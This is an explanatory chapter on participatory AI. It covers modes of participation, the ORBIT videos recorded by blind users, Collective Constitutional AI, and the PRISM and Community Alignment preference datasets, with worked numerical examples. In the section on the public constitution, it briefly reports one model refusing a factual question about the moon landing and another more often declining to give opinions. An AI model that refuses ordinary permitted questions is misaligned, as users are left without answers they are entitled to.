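A participatory approach gives the people who use a system or are affected by it a say in its data, training or rules. When customers only test the damage checker, they can report that it misjudges cracked mugs, but the shop still decides what counts as a crack and which photographs to train on. Of the three remedies human-centred AI researchers propose, participation acts most directly on what a model learns.

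### How much can participants decide?

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four modes of participation by how much people can decide. The table applies them to the damage checker:

| Mode | What people can do | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences | Customers rank three definitions of damage that staff have written |
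| Include | Discuss options that others have set | Customers and staff debate the three definitions |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Customers write definitions with staff, and the shop picks one |
| Own | Decide both the process and the outcome | A customers' association holds the photographs and decides who may train on them, and for what |

A worker paid to label 500 photographs a day according to a shop's instructions shapes the training data but is not participating, because the worker decides nothing. Paid work can still be participation, for example if the shop pays customers to help write the instructions.

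Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of their authors. All 80 projects took people's input on the user interface, but only eight let participants influence the model itself, such as its objective or decision threshold. Project leaders chose the participants in 74. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. None let participants decide against using AI.

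Most of the projects limited participation to parts of the interface. Participants might have made wrong outputs easier to understand or challenge, but they had no direct way to make them less common. The papers date from 2023 or earlier and don't cover companies that involve users without publishing about it.

### Correcting a model by adding examples

In interactive machine learning, users add training examples, see how the model responds and add more where it goes wrong. One simple method works like this for a blind person who wants a phone to tell keys from a wallet:

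1. A trained network turns each picture into a list of numbers, here just two. The user takes two pictures of the keys, which come out as (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two of the wallet, which come out as (8, 6) and (10, 8).

2. The recogniser averages the examples of each object. The keys' average is (3, 2) and the wallet's is (9, 7).

3. The user photographs the keys in a dim hallway, and the picture comes out as (6, 5). It is 4.2 from the keys' average and 3.6 from the wallet's, so the phone announces a wallet.

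4. The user adds the picture as a third example of keys. Their average moves to (4, 3), only 2.8 away, and the phone now gets the picture right.

The correction takes effect at once, without retraining the network, but it can cause a new error. A picture of the wallet at (7, 4) used to be closer to the wallet's average. It is now 3.2 from the keys' average and 3.6 from the wallet's, so the phone mistakes it for the keys, and a user who checks only the hallway picture will not notice.

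*Participatory AI* describes a similar cycle in a high school project, where first-language teachers work with researchers in education, language processing and digital humanities. Students label sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales as positive or negative, train a language model on the labels, test it and revise. They have to discuss what the words meant when Andersen wrote them, so they help to decide what counts as a correct answer. The project pools labels from several classrooms to train stronger models and shares these models with the classes that contributed. The teachers also help to design the tools, so their role is closer to collaboration than consultation.

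*Participatory AI* uses the project to illustrate its principles and gives no figures for how the models' answers changed. Xu and colleagues expect interactive machine learning to give better results than people or algorithms working alone, but did not measure this either.

### Videos by blind and low-vision people

A model trained on photographs taken by sighted people may do badly on those taken by blind people, which more often contain blurred or partly hidden objects. For *ORBIT*, Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) asked blind and low-vision people to record the training data. Ninety-seven people contributed 4,733 videos of 588 objects, including keys, white canes and Braille readers. Most videos showed an object alone, and the rest showed it among other objects.

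The contributors decided which objects mattered to them and named those objects. The researchers chose the task and the models, and developed the filming technique through user studies. Contributors held the phone close to the object, keeping one hand beside it as a guide, and then slowly drew the phone back. The researchers asked for video because it gave a blind person a better chance of capturing the object in at least some frames.

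Massiceti and colleagues trained four kinds of recogniser on part of the collection. They then tested them on 17 users whose videos they had kept out of training. Each recogniser learned a user's objects from some of that user's videos and had to find them in others. For comparison, the researchers trained the same four kinds on Meta-Dataset, an older collection made up of ten image datasets. The table gives the share of video frames that each recognised correctly when the object was alone:

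| Recogniser | Trained on Meta-Dataset | Trained on ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNets | 59.0% | 65.2% |
| CNAPs | 51.9% | 66.2% |
| MAML | 42.6% | 70.6% |
| FineTuner | 61.0% | 69.5% |

ProtoNets uses the method of averages described above. All four did better after training on ORBIT than on Meta-Dataset, although ORBIT has 2.7 million frames and Meta-Dataset has about 53 million pictures. But the ORBIT training videos also came from the same app and followed the same instructions as the test videos. To isolate the benefit of having blind people film, the researchers would have needed videos of the same objects filmed by sighted people using the same technique.

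When the object was among other things, as it usually is at home, recognisers trained on ORBIT got only 50% to 54% of frames right, and ProtoNets scored as low as 25% for some users. The tests used recorded videos, so they did not measure how well people would manage with the recogniser on their phones.

The videos also exposed faults in models that the contributors had not helped build, such as CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP on ORBIT and another collection of blind people's photographs. On average, the versions were 15 percentage points less accurate on these collections than on pictures from the web. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear in any of them.

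Part of the trouble was with objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes. Web collections contain few of them, and the captions in three large training sets mentioned them about 16 times less often than other objects. Training on more web data raised accuracy overall but left the gap between the two kinds of object roughly constant. A few examples of each object helped much more:

| Objects and setting | No examples | Five examples each |
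|---|---|---|
| Assistive objects, alone | 41.8% | 86.2% |
| Other objects, alone | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Assistive objects, among other things | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Other objects, among other things | 50.9% | 69.1% |

With five examples, the gap nearly disappeared for objects shown on their own. For objects shown among others, it was still 14.6 points, and even 40 examples did not close it. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 of the ORBIT clips to test newer models, so the contributors' work now also provides a test that outsiders can repeat on each new model.

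### Rules chosen by the public

People can also help write the rules a chatbot learns to follow. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles called a constitution, and its choices serve as a reward signal. Developers normally write the principles, but for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write them.

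The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training could not meet, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 statements.

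A simple majority vote would let a large group overrule a small one. The researchers therefore used software to sort participants into groups with similar voting patterns, and it found two. They scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose the first group contains two-thirds of the participants. If 95% of it and 30% of the second group support a statement, 73% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.29. A statement with 88% support in one group and 84% in the other scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would be included. They then combined similar statements and turned each into an instruction. For example,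 "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Participants could propose rules as well as vote on them, but they did not discuss the rules with each other or see examples of how a model might apply them. The researchers made all the later decisions.

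Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both used the same data, settings and random seeds, which makes this the best-controlled comparison among the projects described here:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
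| Helpfulness rating, from human comparisons | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine categories |

BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. For instance, a question might mention an old colleague and a young one and ask which of them forgot a password, when the text doesn't contain the answer. The model with the public's rules relied on stereotypes less in every category, and the drop was comparatively large for disability, as one would expect given the public's interest in accessibility.

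The two models' harm ratings differed by 22 Elo points, a barely significant gap that means raters would favour one model about 53% of the time. The paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

Although a representative sample wrote its constitution, the public's model matched the opinions of Americans on survey questions slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the rules on impartiality. If so, rules that people chose together had an effect they probably did not intend.

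The public's model also answered some factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers designed such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so ordinary variation between training runs may account for some of the differences. They also did not measure how closely either model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained in this way follows a particular principle. Even so, in 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

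### Preferences from different populations

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of alternative answers. If most of the raters come from one country or profession, the model learns that group's preferences. To address this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and recorded who gave each rating. They included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, and paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

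Participants first described how they thought an AI model should behave. Then they held about six conversations on topics they chose themselves. They picked topics that reflected their values for two of the conversations, and topics that were controversial where they lived for another two. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike ordinary paid labellers, participants had no instructions about what made an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

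Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful. But when they rated how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26. Their stated preferences were also only weakly related to what they rated highly in conversation. Two models trained on data from the same people, one on their written descriptions of what they wanted and the other on their ratings, might therefore behave differently.

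The choice of raters can decide which model a developer releases. Suppose people in one region give model A an average score of 80 and model B an average of 60, while people in another region give A 40 and B 60. If 70% of the raters come from the first region, A wins by 68 to 60. If only 30% do, B wins by 60 to 52, even though each region's average scores are the same.

Even a well-chosen group of raters can only judge the answers they are shown. If all four answers to a question about caring for elderly parents stress personal freedom, someone who puts family duty first can only choose the least bad one, and that choice will be recorded as a preference for personal freedom. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 for Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. They surveyed 15,000 people, whose preferences varied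 much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Asking a model for varied answers made it easier to learn the raters' different preferences.

PRISM and Community Alignment show that people want different things and that the usual methods of collecting ratings can hide this. They provide weaker evidence about output deviations. To measure those, a developer would have to train one chatbot on ratings from a narrow group and another on ratings from a varied one, then count the answers that new users from each population found unacceptable.

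### Which deviations can participation reduce?

Participation can help most when a system gives unexpected outputs because its makers had the wrong idea of a correct answer. If a shop's staff ignored hairline cracks when they labelled photographs of mugs, customers who return cracked mugs can point this out, and the shop can relabel the photographs before training. This brings the standard closer to what people affected by the system's verdicts expect, though it does not make the standard objective.

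Participants can also add situations that the data lacked, as the ORBIT contributors did, though the benefit may not show in an average. Suppose 2% of the shop's 14,000 weekly returns come from blind customers. The checker gets 30% of their photographs wrong, compared with 4% of everyone else's, so its overall error rate is 4.52%. The shop then collects training photographs from blind customers, which cuts the 30% to 10%. Wrong verdicts for these customers fall from 84 a week to 28, but the overall error rate falls only to 4.12%. On a held-out test of 1,000 photographs, that is about four fewer errors, which could easily be chance. The shop has to test blind customers' photographs separately to see the improvement.

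Participation will not stop a model giving different answers to the same question, because the rounding errors and server load that can cause this do not depend on who supplied the training data. It also will not prevent silent updates. For example, a provider can edit its system prompt and override a rule that a thousand people voted for. Participants could stop this only if they also had a say over releases, which none of the projects above gave them. They can detect some changes by rerunning tests on data they have collected, just as researchers reused the ORBIT videos to test later models.

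New data and rules can also have side effects, as the public constitution apparently did on survey questions, so the retrained model still needs regression tests.

### Unpaid work, token consultation and scale

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They warn of "participation washing", in which a project is presented as empowering people but mainly extracts something from them. Much participation as work goes unnoticed. When a website asks visitors to click on every picture of a traffic light to prove they are human, the clicks can help train an image recogniser, but the visitors have no say in how it is used.

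ORBIT treated its contributors better than that. They knew what the videos were for and consented. In the first round each received a £50 voucher, and in the second the project gave £25 to a charity the contributor chose. But anyone may use the videos, even commercially, provided they credit the source. Contributors could ask the researchers to delete their videos from the server, but that would not remove copies other people had already downloaded, so contributors had no lasting control over the data they helped to create.

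Consultation can be a token gesture. Abeba Birhane and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that including people in a group does not mean they take part in its decisions. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues respond that this is not always true, because a token exercise can replace a more meaningful one or strengthen those who already have power. They recommend that each project state in advance which decisions participants can influence and how much weight their views will carry. Outsiders could then at least check whether the project did what it promised.

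Some projects replace the people affected with stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues found teachers speaking for children and employees speaking for customers of similar backgrounds. Other projects train a model to predict what participants would choose, then use its predictions as their votes. Such a model can go out of date. In one project, participants' priorities changed while they were still answering the comparison questions, because the questions made them think about other people's needs.

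The hardest objection to answer is that participation does not scale. A workshop can involve 20 people for months, while a general chatbot serves hundreds of millions and learns from text by people who will never hear of the workshop. *Participatory AI*, a paper by Scandinavian researchers, concedes that no community process can overcome the cost and scale of training such a model. The paper focuses instead on systems that organisations adapt from general models for a particular school, farm or factory, where participants' knowledge can shape the training data and the rules. It draws on a tradition that began in the 1970s, when Scandinavian workers and trade unions won a say in how employers automated their jobs.

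*Participatory AI* also cites a project in which people without formal training helped to build translation systems for over 30 African languages, evidence that participation can extend beyond one workplace. Other researchers it cites argue that participation needs the kind of sustained investment that allowed commercial AI to grow. Larger projects are possible, then, but participants are still limited in what they can change. If the shop adapts a rented chatbot, its customers can help to write the refund rules and the examples, but only the provider can fix a fault in the underlying model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants did influence the training of a general chatbot, but only because Anthropic took part and let the experiment use its methods.

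### Participants who disagree

More participation can reveal disagreements that no amount of data will settle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone, although the scoring method lets a large enough opinion group block a statement. The method protects only groups that the software detects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants use screen readers and are spread evenly across the two detected groups. If all 20 reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, and the statement is easily included.

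People who agree on principles can also disagree about how to apply them. Nearly everyone may want a chatbot to be both honest and kind, but it may have to choose between the two when a customer has a bad plan for selling hand-painted mugs. Huang and colleagues gave no rule for such conflicts and left the trade-offs to the model. They suggest letting participants discuss the rules and judge particular answers, which would reveal some disagreements before training.

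For simpler judgements, a developer can preserve the disagreement. Suppose 100 people look at a mug with a hairline crack and 60 call it damaged. If the shop records only the majority's view, training pushes the checker's estimated chance of damage towards 1. If it keeps all 100 labels and uses a standard loss function, the average loss for an estimate p is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = 0.6. The checker then learns that people are divided, and the shop can send such mugs to an employee instead of deciding automatically. The employee still has to pay the refund or refuse it, and at least 40 of the 100 people will think the decision is wrong.
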